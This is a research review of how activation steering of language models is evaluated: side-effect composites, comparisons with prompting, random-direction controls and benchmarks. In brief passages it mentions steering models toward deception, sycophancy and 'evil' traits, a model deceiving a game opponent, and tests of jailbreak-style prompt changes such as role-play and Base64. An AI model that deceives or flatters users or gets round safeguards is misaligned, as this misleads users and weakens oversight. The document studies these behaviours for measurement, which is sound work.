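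Averaging the curves over several targets can change how methods rank. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered models towards seven emotions. PCA, which steers along the main direction of variation in the activations, had an average curve well below that of difference of means, but it scored higher when the strength was tuned separately for each emotion. The rankings differed because PCA's best strength varied more from one emotion to another. The average curve suits users who need one setting for all targets, while tuned scores from a held-out test are more useful to those who can tune each target separately.

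### How SteerScope compares 23 methods

SteerScope, the evaluation suite that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, is the broadest comparison described here. It covers 23 methods, of which 19 edit activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the model. Yang and colleagues ran them on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using up to 500 concepts that the model had to work into its answers.

One of the 15 metrics measures the target effect, which is the rise in concept expression on a judge's scale from 0 to 2. Another measures how well steering carries over to other languages, and two measure how much a method depends on its training data. The other 11 measure side effects:

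| Area | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Language quality | Fluency |
| Capabilities | Relevance to the instruction, IFEval, MMLU, MATH, SuperGLUE (language understanding) |
| Safety and reliability | TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, success of attempts to get around safeguards, refusals of harmless requests |

To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the length of its scale and take the average:

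dₖ = (unsteered score − steered score) / length of the scale

composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

They reverse the subtraction for metrics where a lower score is better. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 on its 0-to-2 scale counts as 0.1, as does a 10-point fall in MMLU accuracy. A composite of 0.1 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale.

The main baseline was the tailored prompt described earlier. On both models, no steering method produced stronger concept expression than this prompt without a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that train their intervention generally had a better balance of concept expression and side effects than those that compute a direction from averages.

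Steering may still be worth its extra side effects for a user who needs a stronger effect than the prompt produces, since the prompt has a single setting and some steering methods exceed its effect. On this evidence, there is little reason to steer when the prompt's effect is enough.

### How far the composite can be trusted

Equal weighting is only one option, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three types of random weights, using a million sets of each type. The table shows the share of sets for which no other setting had both a larger effect and a smaller composite side effect than the prompt.

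| Type of weighting | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal weights | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| All weightings equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Most of the weight on a few side effects | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result hardly depends on the weights unless a few side effects get nearly all the weight. This exception matters to users who need one particular ability. Some steering methods did better than the prompt on individual capability tests, so a user who needs only mathematics should look at the mathematics curve.

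An average of 11 numbers can also hide a severe loss. If accuracy in mathematics falls by 44 points and nothing else changes, the composite is only 0.04. A 20-point fall in successful attacks, which is a safety improvement, offsets a 20-point fall in mathematics.

The methods ranked differently depending on the side effect measured. Agreement between these rankings was mixed on the smaller model and generally better on the larger one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model scored too low on some tests to show a loss. The ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. Perhaps a badly damaged model rambles instead of refusing, which would improve its score on that measure.

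Some methods slightly improved other abilities at low strength. On Gemma 2 2B, the gains in MMLU accuracy disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction. If small disturbances were helpful in general, the gains should have appeared in both directions, so they seem to come from the concept itself.

The study has other limits. Both models are small, and every method that acts at a single layer was applied at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one. Another layer might suit some methods better. The relevance score also penalizes unrelated material that the steering was meant to insert, but it is only one of the 11 side effects. Based on the English part of the language test, relevance losses account for roughly a fifth of A-PSR's composite on the smaller model and less than a tenth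 on the larger one.

### The case for steering

The usual argument for steering over prompting is that its strength can be finely adjusted, whereas a request to be "slightly warmer" doesn't specify how much warmer. Raj found that steering shifted sycophancy in written answers in the intended direction. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score was 1.35 with steering against sycophancy, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. The hallucination score, however, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering against made-up answers seems to have produced more of them.

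Some studies also report that steering beats prompting on the target. *Steer Like the LLM*, which introduced A-PSR, trained it to reproduce the changes that a prompt causes in the model's activations. The study compared how strongly three models expressed the traits evil, sycophantic and hallucinating, with the steering strength set so that the text was as coherent as with prompting:

| Model | Prompting | A-PSR | Difference of means at one layer |
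|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 34.8 |

A-PSR had a clear advantage on Qwen and almost none on the Llama models, while the most common method did much worse. A-PSR also beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, though it made the 2B model's answers noticeably less relevant. These comparisons are made at equal coherence but don't test knowledge or mathematics. SteerScope tests both, and in its results A-PSR had a larger effect but also larger side effects.

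The same study found that steering and prompting work well together. With a prompt alone, Phi-3 mini followed format instructions 72.5% of the time. Adding one form of steering raised this to 89.8%, while coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2.

Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, a version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*. Steering scored slightly higher on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1), which requires the model to use facts about them. Across all the trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering average includes behaviours on which steering failed, so it may understate how coherent the personality answers were. Steering's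 3-point lead on personality traits is hard to judge without knowing the coherence at those same settings.

Blas and colleagues found that steering usually beat prompting at changing personality, but they tested no other abilities. For a fair comparison, researchers need to run the same ability tests on both methods and put as much effort into the prompt as into the steering vector.

### Controls with random directions

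A prompting baseline shows whether there is a cheaper way to get the effect. It doesn't show whether the effect depends on the chosen direction, since any large push might disturb the model enough to change its behaviour. Three kinds of control address this:

| Control | How to make it | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Draw a random direction and give it the length of the steering vector | Any push of this size has the effect |
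| Shuffled labels | Swap the two examples in each pair with probability one half, then build the direction as usual | The examples and the recipe produce the effect even without the right labels |
| Matched KL divergence | Scale a random direction until it changes predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does | Any equally large disturbance of the output has the effect |

Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than others. For small steering strengths c,

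KL ≈ ½ c² s

where s is the model's sensitivity to the direction. If s is 0.08 for the steering vector and 0.005 for a random one, strength 1 gives KL divergences of 0.04 and 0.0025. The random vector needs strength 4 to match. At equal length, it would have been too mild a test.

Raj ran all three controls on 109 steering settings, with 20 control directions of each kind per setting. The effect, measured as the rise in the probability of the intended answer, averaged 0.124 for the real steering vectors.

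| Control | Average effect | Settings where steering beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Matched KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |

The averages are of limited use because opposite effects cancel. A random direction is as likely to push a behaviour up as down. Raj also steered every behaviour both ways, so a general disturbance that always reduced sycophancy, for example, would count as a success in half of the settings and a failure in the other half. The last column is better evidence. It shows that the learned direction usually mattered, but that in about a quarter of the settings at least one shuffled direction did about as well. With only 20 directions, however, the estimate of the 97.5th percentile is rough.

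Controls need the same advantages as the method under test. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steered a model successfully at a fixed strength, but could when the method learned to vary the strength with the context. A learned method that beats a fixed random vector may therefore do so because of its adjustable strength rather than its direction.

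Raj tested the controls only for the target effect. Running the ability tests on them too would help explain why steering reduces capability. If random directions of equal length lower arithmetic scores as much as steering does, the cause is probably the size of the vector, and a smaller one may help. If they do no harm, the steering direction itself interferes with arithmetic. In the deception study described earlier, random vectors hardly changed perplexity while some steering vectors raised it sharply, which fits the second explanation.

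### Why shuffled directions can still steer

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined one steering vector in detail. It made Qwen3 14B less sycophantic, raising the log-odds of the intended answer by 4.23. They compared it with 320 random directions, 320 shuffled ones and 320 drawn from the eight main directions of variation in the activations, matching all of them for KL divergence on neutral prompts.

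The random directions had 26.5% of the steering vector's effect on average, so general disturbance alone seems to have made the model somewhat less inclined to agree with the user. None of the random directions matched the steering vector's effect, but four of the shuffled directions exceeded it.

Those four had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, so they were nearly the same direction. A quarter of all the shuffled directions had a similarity above 0.5. This happens because the differences between paired examples tend to point the same way. Random swaps rarely cancel them exactly, and rescaling the remainder to full length can produce a direction close to the original or its opposite. Using more pairs doesn't fix this. It probably also explains why shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat in Raj's study. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the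 shuffled directions are to the real one, which takes no extra runs of the model.

A vector can also beat random directions without being the only direction that works. Directions with a similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector still had 73% of its effect.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether reducing sycophancy made models more accurate. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user asserts a wrong answer and one in which the user is right. They tested two models and scored each in two ways, which gave four cases. Steering improved the score for prompts with a wrong user in all four, but lowered the score for prompts with a right user in three. In those three cases, the model seems to have started disagreeing with users more without becoming more accurate. If the study had tested only prompts with a wrong user, steering would have looked successful in every case.

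### What FaithSteer-BENCH covers

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four steering methods would be usable in practice on six models. A method must change the target behaviour reliably, preserve accuracy on four general benchmarks, and keep working when the prompt changes, for example through role-play instructions, translation or Base64 encoding.

In a summary of refusal steering results for two methods on four models, none of the eight combinations met all three requirements. Difference of means met the requirement to preserve general accuracy on all four models, while inference-time intervention failed it on all four.

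SteerScope covers more side effects and includes prompting baselines, while FaithSteer-BENCH tests more ways of changing the prompt. FaithSteer-BENCH's tests are all multiple-choice, so they can't detect damage to written reasoning. Ding and colleagues also test each method at only one strength, the one that gave the most control over the behaviour on a calibration set. They acknowledge that this doesn't capture the full trade-off. A method that failed on accuracy might have passed at a lower strength with slightly less control.

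The Base64 results are also hard to interpret because the average probability of the intended answer was close to 0.5 for nearly every model and method, which is what guessing between two answers would give. Small models may be unable to read Base64. Researchers would need to test an unsteered model on the same encoded prompts before attributing the results to steering.

### Steering as a research instrument

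Researchers also steer models to learn how they work. *Line of Sight* (2025) points out that a classifier may find information in the activations that the model never uses. If adding a direction that represents this information changes the output as predicted, that is evidence that the model uses it.

The evidence is weaker when steering makes a behaviour less common. If a model deceives its opponent in 60% of games and steering lowers this to 20%, the direction might control the tendency to deceive. But deception also requires the model to track what the opponent knows and keep its story consistent, so a model that has lost these abilities will also deceive less. If random directions with the same KL divergence also lower the rate to about 20%, general disturbance is the more likely explanation. If they leave it near 60%, the direction matters, but the model could still need it to keep track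 of the game.

The researcher can separate these possibilities by testing the abilities that deception requires in a setting where the model has no motive to deceive. The steered model could answer questions about what each player knows and write a convincing lie for a character in a story. If it does both as well as the unsteered model, its honesty is much less likely to come from a loss of ability.

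*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used several such checks on a direction meant to make Gemma 2 9B explain things by analogy. Steering with this direction raised the model's overall score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of equal length left it unchanged. The paper also tested the steering vector on creative writing prompts that didn't call for analogies, to check that the vector wasn't merely simplifying the text. Steering lengthened these answers from 49 to 57 tokens and added more analogies, with no loss of fluency.

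Subtracting the vector lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that naturally call for analogies. This decrease needs more supporting evidence than the increase from adding the vector, because damage to the model can easily make analogies rarer or worse but is unlikely to produce good ones. Asking the steered model to complete analogies with known answers would show whether it could still form them.
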